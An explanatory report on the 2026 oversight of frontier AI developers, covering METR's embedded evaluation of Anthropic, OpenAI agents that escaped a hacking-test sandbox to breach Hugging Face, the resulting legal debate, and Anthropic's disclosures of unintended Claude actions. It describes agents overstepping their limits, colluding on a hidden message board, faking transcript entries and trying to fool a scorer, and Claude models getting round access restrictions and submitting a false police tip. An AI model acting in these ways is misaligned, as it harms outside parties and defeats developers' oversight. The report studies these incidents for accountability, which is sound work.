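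They then varied three resources: how much of the model the probe had access to, how many queries the auditor could make, and the size of the probe, which stood for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answers. At the next, it also received how strongly the model favoured each answer, and after that the hidden layers, which are the model's intermediate calculations, beginning with those nearest the output. By training probes on many combinations, Goyal and colleagues could find cases in which more of one resource made up for less of another.

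The value of access to a model's internals depended on the task. Queries and computing power mattered more than access when the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Access was decisive for catching a developer that had answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Seeing the first available hidden layer helped a great deal in detecting lies by large language models, while more queries and computing power helped modestly. More computing power also helped the probe detect kinds of lies absent from its training, but deeper access did not always help.

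A company that refuses to reveal a model's internals could therefore still support a sound fairness audit by allowing more queries. More queries would be a poor substitute for access to the internals if the auditor suspected the company of supplying false answers. A rule that gave every auditor the same level of access would give some more than they need and others too little.

For these experiments, the researchers trained 3,150 small classifiers and used four large language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters, but they did not test frontier models. They also did not measure the value of internal records or conversations with staff, which embedded evaluators rely on heavily, although Goyal and colleagues suggest that other researchers could extend the method to documentation and logs. Access to such material is also of limited use to people who do not know what to look for.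 Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made a similar point about the METR agreement, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### METR's estimate of research speed at Anthropic

METR's investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what an evaluator can learn from internal records. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, mostly before Anthropic announced the employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the METR team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Over 11 weeks, that is roughly half a year of one person's work.

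The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It also saw employee surveys, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic provided forecasts for a future model. Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests.

METR based its main calculation on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

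Unreleased models were important to this result. Brinsa explains that METR could date each one by when most Anthropic employees got access, which put it on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old speed. That argument is much harder to sustain when the internal models are included, and no one without inside access could have included them.

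The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR changed its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this fall occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's models have also come close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. The scores cover only well-specified tasks, so they may be a poor guide to progress in messier work.

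METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, or a rise from 1 to about 1.7. Anthropic could still have reached its early-warning threshold. Staff were already using AI between March 2024 and October 2025, so METR's baseline includes some of the help that the threshold is meant to count.

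METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the evaluators simply found what they expected.

### The redacted evidence

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress,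 and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers speed up. That plausibly applies to the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, but nobody outside can check whether it applies to each of the other redacted items. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

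The redactions probably matter least for the headline figure. METR's range of 1.3 to 3, which it gave after seeing everything, is about as wide as the 1.1 to 2.9 from the published benchmark analysis, and readers can examine that analysis and its assumptions. They are much less able to judge what will happen next. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A government would need that analysis to estimate how much time it had to prepare.

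METR wrote that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same documents. METR could warn readers about this by using its right to say that redactions mattered, but that would not give them the means to resolve the uncertainty. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

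Showing the unredacted report to someone else would help more than asking Anthropic to publish it. A second group of evaluators could check METR's reasoning, or a regulator could receive the report in confidence, as the EU's AI Office already does with Model Reports. Mowshowitz suggested that the US Congress subpoena the report from Anthropic. None of these options would require Anthropic to reveal its methods to competitors.

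Anthropic also limited METR's investigation by withdrawing, partway through the work, from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the withdrawal does not show that the result would have been embarrassing. It shows that an evaluator can report a company's refusal but cannot force the company to cooperate.

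### Are embedded evaluators like bank examiners?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside some banks. SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR was not meaningfully independent, had too few staff, and held only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges added that presenting METR as a real check could even help Anthropic avoid proper oversight.

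METR is more independent financially than socially. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, in the form of tokens. By contrast, companies normally pay the accounting firms that audit them.

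Personal ties are harder to avoid, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know each other. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants. During the study of research speed, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. US law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, and OpenAI's rules for its evaluators also include cooling-off periods.

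The shared background worries people with different politics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI very seriously. These critics might expect METR to exaggerate the danger, whereas Gyges expects it to be too gentle with Anthropic. METR's publications give some support to both concerns but don't settle either. METR said that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold that the company had publicly denied crossing, but also admitted leaving some unflattering claims out of its pilot report.

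METR's website lists only 25 technical staff besides its leaders. Six of its people now work inside Anthropic, while others prepare to assess OpenAI. A team of six has to choose which of Anthropic's activities to examine, and most will go unexamined at any given time. Even a large team with legal powers may not prevent serious failures. In 2012 the main US regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan Chase alone, and they did not prevent the bank from losing more than $6 billion on a set of complex trades.

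The comparison with banking fails on authority. A bank examiner has a legal right to see the bank's records, and the agency behind the examiner can order changes, impose fines and remove managers. METR can only ask, advise and publish. For example, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the version in use, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

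METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in that it publishes its conclusions, including the ones Anthropic disputes, and can say when redactions affected them. Bank examination reports are normally confidential, so the public may learn about a bank's problems only when it fails. METR's advantage became more valuable in October, a month after Gyges wrote, when Anthropic gave up its veto. But publishing is also the power METR has most reason to use sparingly because, as it noted, its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

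METR describes its role more modestly than Amodei did. It says it wants to give the public and governments evidence and early warnings, and it calls for independent institutions that can analyse them. Evidence from an evaluator can support accountability if someone else has the power to act on it. Several bills in Congress would make outside audits compulsory and would also stop companies from ending inconvenient ones. Until one becomes law, if Anthropic withdrew METR's access, METR could tell the public, but Anthropic would be free to carry on.

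## OpenAI's agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face

AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. This happened four months before OpenAI signed agreements with embedded evaluators. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company did not learn of the intrusion for about a week. California's new reporting law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about it. The state later sued OpenAI, which raised the question of whether a developer is responsible for harm it says it did not expect.

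### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, because they would have hidden how capable the models were. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

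OpenAI's agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal system that supplied software packages, then used flaws in the same system to reach the internet. Similar things had happened during training since May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another messages during training and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw signs of both in late May |
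| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package system | A security alert went off; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package system until it failed | Found the takeover, shut the system down, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face users' credentials that were publicly exposed | Did not know |
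| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not know |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Contacted Hugging Face, which had announced the breach on 16 July, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure | Investigated a security alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and told the public the next day |

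The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach, and that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have first heard about the attack from Hugging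 Face.

### What the companies and outside reviewers published

Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier announcement, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI gave more details at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August it published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour.

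*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board during the period studied, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But they believed that ExploitGym's automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

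Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. A few refused, but more than 90% of the agents that were active on the message board when the attack grew took part. UK AISI later found the same pattern in Claude Mythos 5.

The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of computing. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the rest on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The reviewers noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out.

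OpenAI set the period for the investigation and agreed on seven questions with the reviewers. These covered what the agents did and why, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well it investigated the incident, or how the behaviour arose in training. A court deciding whether OpenAI was careless would care most about the excluded questions, and the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account to answer them.

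That account is fairly frank. OpenAI's technical report says that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day says in one place that they "should have". The difference may be accidental, but it could matter legally, because "should have" comes close to admitting fault for not acting sooner, while "could have" admits only that OpenAI had the chance. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. The outside reviewers described the prompt in general terms and said it told each agent to use only the weakness specified in the task.

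### Why SB 53 did not require a report

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. This is clearly right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the Act.

Nobody was hurt, which rules out the two kinds of incident that require death or bodily injury: a breach involving a model's weights, and loss of control. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but the damage they did was to computers.

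Harm from a catastrophic risk is a closer match. The Act's definition of such a risk covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control, and the agents did both. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, and no published account suggests losses close to that.

It is harder to dismiss the remaining kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Act's exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit this sort of deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym measures hacking ability, and OpenAI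 did not design it to find out whether agents would falsify their records.

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another.

OpenAI would have a reasonable defence. The faked entries the reviewers found were small experiments, and the agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people. The state would also have to show that the deception revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Still, Snow gave his answer 16 days before the reviewers published this evidence. His answer may have been correct, but the published facts do not settle it as easily as the other three.

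### A definition based on loss of control

A different law might require a report whenever a model gets around its developer's limits and either reaches an outside system or takes administrator control of an internal one. That rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face and, more usefully, some of the earlier events.

In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet. If that had counted as discovery, OpenAI would have owed California a report by about 10 June under the state's existing 15-day deadline, a month before the attack. On 5 July, OpenAI confirmed that agents had taken over its package system. A report on that would have been due in California on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and under New York's 72-hour deadline on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A wider definition therefore gives much less warning if the deadline is long.

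A legal duty to report a model's escape might have helped indirectly, because someone at OpenAI would have had to find out what had happened and explain it in writing. On 27 June the on-call staff decided the test could continue, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. A report would not have stopped the tests, because the Office of Emergency Services has no power to halt them.

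If developers had to report every loss of control, a small state office could miss an important report among dozens of minor ones. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and some of those episodes may have been trivial. A law could require a full report only when an agent affects someone outside the company or gains high-level access, and a periodic count of the rest. KQED has asked how often models escape at companies that do not mention it, and even a simple count would show this.

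Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. Pho reported that by September he was saying Governor Newsom had been wrong to veto his earlier, broader bill.

### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general were able to investigate OpenAI without SB 53. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served its own subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November.

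The suit makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI's way of testing models is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. The second is that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards, which would violate the state's unfair competition law. The Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The suit also seeks civil penalties.

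In its complaint, the California Attorney General's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state thus rejects the popular story of rogue machines and, in Nissenbaum's terms, looks for the people who made the decisions instead of blaming the computer. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

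One difficulty for the nuisance claim is that nuisance law mostly deals with continuing problems, and the attack on Hugging Face ended in July. This is probably why the complaint also describes later discoveries, including intrusions into foreign government databases that hold health information. Courts also disagree about what nuisance law covers. A California appeals court ruled in 2017 that paint companies had to help pay to remove lead paint from homes because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, saying that such claims did not belong in nuisance law.

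The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public. Bonta says the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that it was not monitoring chains of thought in the tests that led to the attack, though it was doing so for most of its internal coding agents and in many of its training runs. A general statement that OpenAI monitors its models might have been true and still have misled readers about those tests. The state has to prove only that the company claimed more control over its models than it had, not that it understood them badly.

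OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

US courts have long been wary of this kind of defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs at the time had none, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, if every laboratory tests dangerous models without enough monitoring, they may all be careless. OpenAI's reply is more persuasive as an objection to the remedy, because an order that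 binds one company would let its competitors keep testing as before.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen brought a much broader case in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

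Such warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger. They are weaker evidence that any particular practice is unlawful, because they mostly concern what future systems might do, and the executives who gave them usually argued that careful companies should keep building. Private parties that sue under this law must also show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff time to respond to the practice, so the nonprofits may meet it. They will find it harder to persuade a judge to halt the work of five companies because of harm that has not happened yet. Bonta's case is narrower and concerns a specific incident, with identifiable dates, servers and a victim.

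### Is unpredictability an excuse?

If Hugging Face or anyone else sued for their losses, the most familiar claim would be negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk and causing harm as a result. The defendant needs to have been able to foresee the general kind of harm, but not the exact way it came about. For example, a builder who leaves a hole in the pavement can be responsible for an injury without knowing who would fall in. A developer therefore could not avoid liability just by arguing that nobody can foresee what a frontier model will do.

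On this view, a developer's admission that its model is unpredictable is stronger as evidence that it knew of the danger than as an excuse. The California complaint uses the admission as such evidence, alleging that OpenAI was "well aware" that its models "do not behave predictably".

Every frontier developer says that its models are unpredictable. If that were enough to make any harm foreseeable, developers would be responsible for everything their models did, and it would hardly matter whether they had taken reasonable care. A court would probably want more specific warnings, and there were several in this case. By the time OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, its agents had already reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal system.

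OpenAI's technical report describes a rare and unexpected combination of events, in which the agents used previously unknown software flaws and cooperated in a way that OpenAI had not intended. The use of unknown flaws is weak support for calling the events unexpected, because the company was testing how good its models were at finding such flaws. The unintended cooperation supports that claim better for the events of May than for those of July. OpenAI also says that the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know about the message board. But an internal team had seen the messages in May, and the law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company.

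Under a well-known rule from a 1947 decision by the American judge Learned Hand, failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitoring a test costs $1 million and that an escape would cause $50 million in damage. The developer should then pay for monitoring if the chance of an escape is above 2%.

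Even a small chance of harm justifies a precaution that takes little effort, so it matters less that a developer may not know whether the chance is 1% or 10%. OpenAI already had monitors that it used elsewhere. It found afterwards that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This evidence is damaging but not conclusive, because OpenAI had improved that version with hindsight. The need to measure the models' full ability doesn't explain the lack of monitoring either, because OpenAI could have watched the agents without spoiling the measurement, as blocking their attacks would have done.

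Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force, because courts can use them to decide what reasonable care requires. SB 53 might help a plaintiff similarly. According to its findings, quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". That language creates no right to sue, but a court could cite it.

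Negligence law has serious weaknesses as a way to control these risks. The injured party has to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, in a field with few settled practices, and the defendant holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face had its own logs and OpenAI's reports, but a smaller victim might never learn whose model had attacked it. Courts also often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses. Because courts in negligence cases examine particular precautions, they seldom consider whether a company should have been doing something so risky at all. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would not be liable for negligence, even if its model caused enormous harm.

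### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the injured party does not have to show that anyone was careless. US courts apply it to some defective products and to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with explosives, that are uncommon and remain highly risky even when done carefully. Owners of wild animals are also strictly liable because such animals are known to be hard to predict, a reason that fits AI rather well. A tiger's owner cannot avoid liability by showing that the tiger had always been gentle.

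A developer that answers a negligence claim by arguing that no reasonable care could have contained its agents strengthens the case for strict liability, because the argument makes its testing look more like an abnormally dangerous activity. OpenAI's own findings suggest that ordinary monitoring would have caught the attack. If so, care can make such testing much safer, and negligence is the better standard.

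Supporters say that strict liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, and to hold back when they cannot find any. It also puts the cost of not knowing on the company that chose to take the risk and hoped to profit from it. Florida has already made a strict liability claim in a different setting, alongside a negligence claim, in its June suit over ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). Neither is among the main claims in California's case.

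Critics reply that the rule would punish careful and careless developers alike whenever something went wrong. A company might avoid useful work, such as testing whether a model can hack, because it would have to pay for any accident, which would be bad if the tests prevent worse accidents later. The traditional rule for dangerous activities covers physical harm, so it might not help a company that had lost data. Under strict liability, the victim would still have to prove what caused the harm, which is difficult when one firm trains a model, another adapts it and a third gives it access to a network.

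### Harm too large to compensate

Neither rule works well for the largest risks. A company that caused a trillion dollars of damage would go bankrupt long before it had paid for it all, and after a sufficiently bad disaster there might be no courts left to hear the claim. The company therefore has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues note that a 1957 US law caps the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available, which helps victims get money quickly but doesn't limit the damage.

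In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay in advance for the risk of disasters that nobody could make them pay for afterwards. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, and the same failure could have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe. Weil would drop the usual US requirement to prove malice or recklessness for punitive damages. He would also make developers carry insurance, and hold them strictly liable for harm from advanced systems whose abilities they cannot predict or control.

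Suppose a careless test has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, which is an expected cost of $1 million. Suppose it also has a one-in-100 chance of causing a small intrusion that costs the victim $2 million. To make the developer bear the full expected cost of the catastrophe, a court would have to add $100 million to the damages for each such intrusion, since 1% of $100 million is $1 million. A developer that expected this would spend much more on preventing small intrusions than the $2 million in ordinary damages would justify.

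The Hugging Face incident looks like the sort of near miss that Weil has in mind. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But the extra damages depend on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. In the example, they would be $1 million if the chance were one in 100 million and $10 billion if it were one in 10,000. Judges and juries would have to choose between expert estimates that far apart, and a developer could not plan around the result.

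US Supreme Court rulings are another obstacle. In 2003 the court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and in the example the extra damages are 50 times the victim's loss. In 2007 it added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. That makes it even harder to charge for harm that a catastrophe might have caused but did not. Legislatures could collect the money in another way, such as a fine or a fee based on risk, but a regulator would then need to know the same probability, which is unknown.

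Weil's proposal also depends on near misses happening before a disaster and on someone discovering them. OpenAI missed several chances to recognise a near miss inside its own company. A developer that expected to pay $100 million for each escape would have a strong reason both to prevent escapes and to avoid looking for them too closely.

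## Anthropic's reports of unintended actions on real websites

Hugging Face noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents and announced it. Most unintended actions by AI agents are much smaller, and the people they affect may never learn of them unless the developer finds out. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on actions Claude had taken on real websites that nobody at the company intended. In one case, Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. A developer that discovers such an action has to decide what to disclose, to whom and how soon, often before it knows why the model did it.

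### How Anthropic found the cases

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests in July. Anthropic had already strengthened its security and its monitoring of internal coding agents but had paid less attention to evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. It watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

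The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but an error in the partner's test environment had left the connection open. The search had missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling records for METR. In these they found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

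The October report came from a wider search that included less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds. The table draws on 박정환's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

| What Claude did | Example | Models involved | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
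| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Ran a scientific calculation on a university's server | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | Web search and science tests, internal evaluations |
| Submitted a sensitive form when it should not have | Sent the false tip to the police | Haiku 4.5, an unreleased research model | Computer-use tests, internal use |
| Got around a token or fee that restricted access to data | Obtained data from a local government's map site | Mythos 5 | A test of expert knowledge, internal use |
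| Used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool | Shortened web addresses that were too long for the tool | Opus 5, Mythos 5 and others | Internal use at first; the operator of one service also complained |

In the earlier incidents, the models had been given hacking exercises, but the cases Anthropic described in October arose during ordinary tasks such as searching the web, analysing data and filling in forms. Anthropic considered them much less severe and said they had "minimal real-world impact". It is still searching lower-risk transcripts, records of internal use and training environments with internet access, so its next report might list more cases only because it had looked in more places.

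### What Anthropic thinks went wrong

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The company thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating more clearly which sites and actions were allowed. But people give agents vague instructions every day, so better test instructions would not solve the problem for customers.

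Anthropic's main hypothesis is that this persistence came from reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards during training by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. A model that has learned that workarounds succeed may try them elsewhere. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments with loopholes. In simulations, that model became willing to break out of its sandbox, attack other organisations' systems and tamper with its own scoring. Anthropic's released models did not go as far in the same simulations.

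The experiment makes reward hacking a plausible cause, but does not establish that it caused the false tip or any other particular case. In September Anthropic looked for the source of the faulty reasoning in its more serious incidents and found no single root cause. The reasoning did not become more common as training went on, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the training environments directly rewarded it.

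Anthropic acted before it had settled the cause. It said it was changing its training, and it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate. Turning off access keeps models from reaching real websites during these evaluations, whatever caused the behavior. It also keeps Anthropic from comparing its models with others on web search tests, which developers normally run on the live internet.

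The suspension also covers only part of the problem, because some of the cases came from internal use rather than evaluations, and customers' agents use the web too. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, notes that Anthropic acknowledged its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, which are central to what the company sells. He also takes the slow discovery of the cases as a sign that Anthropic did not know in real time what its software was doing.

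### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where police ask the public for information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

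Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted and two days before Anthropic published its report. The police had known nothing about the incident. In a statement, they said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information. They also called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026).

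Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the incident. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the discovery took Anthropic over two months. If so, Anthropic discovered the tip after 18 September and had known about it for less than 20 days when it told the police. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, like California's, would not have counted the first 62 days. A rule meant to shorten that period would have to require developers to look for such incidents.

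The remaining time is harder to excuse if it was close to 20 days. The police only needed to know when the tip arrived, what it said and that an AI model had written it. Anthropic could have told them this without understanding why Claude did it. The delay did no practical harm, because the tip had gone to spam. If a detective had received it, the police could have spent those weeks following a false lead or raised a family's hopes.

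The human decisions are fairly clear even though the model's reasons are uncertain. Someone at Anthropic chose to let a model invent tasks and perform them on random live pages, with no effective barrier to submitting a form. Such a barrier would have stopped the tip even if nobody knew why Claude wrote it. Haiku 4.5 is far from Anthropic's most capable model, so safeguards that apply only to the most capable ones would miss cases like this.

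Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, but its public report did not name the affected organisations. Anthropic said they had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. The security risk is a good reason not to disclose a flaw in a university's server until the university has fixed it. That reason applies less to a false tip, but it is still reasonable to let the affected organisation decide whether to be named. The Philadelphia police chose to speak publicly, which they could do only because Anthropic had told them.

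### Investigating why a model acted

The UK AISI test in July 2026 had much more serious results. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It published a first report on 4 August, and on 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate assessments of the model's behaviour.

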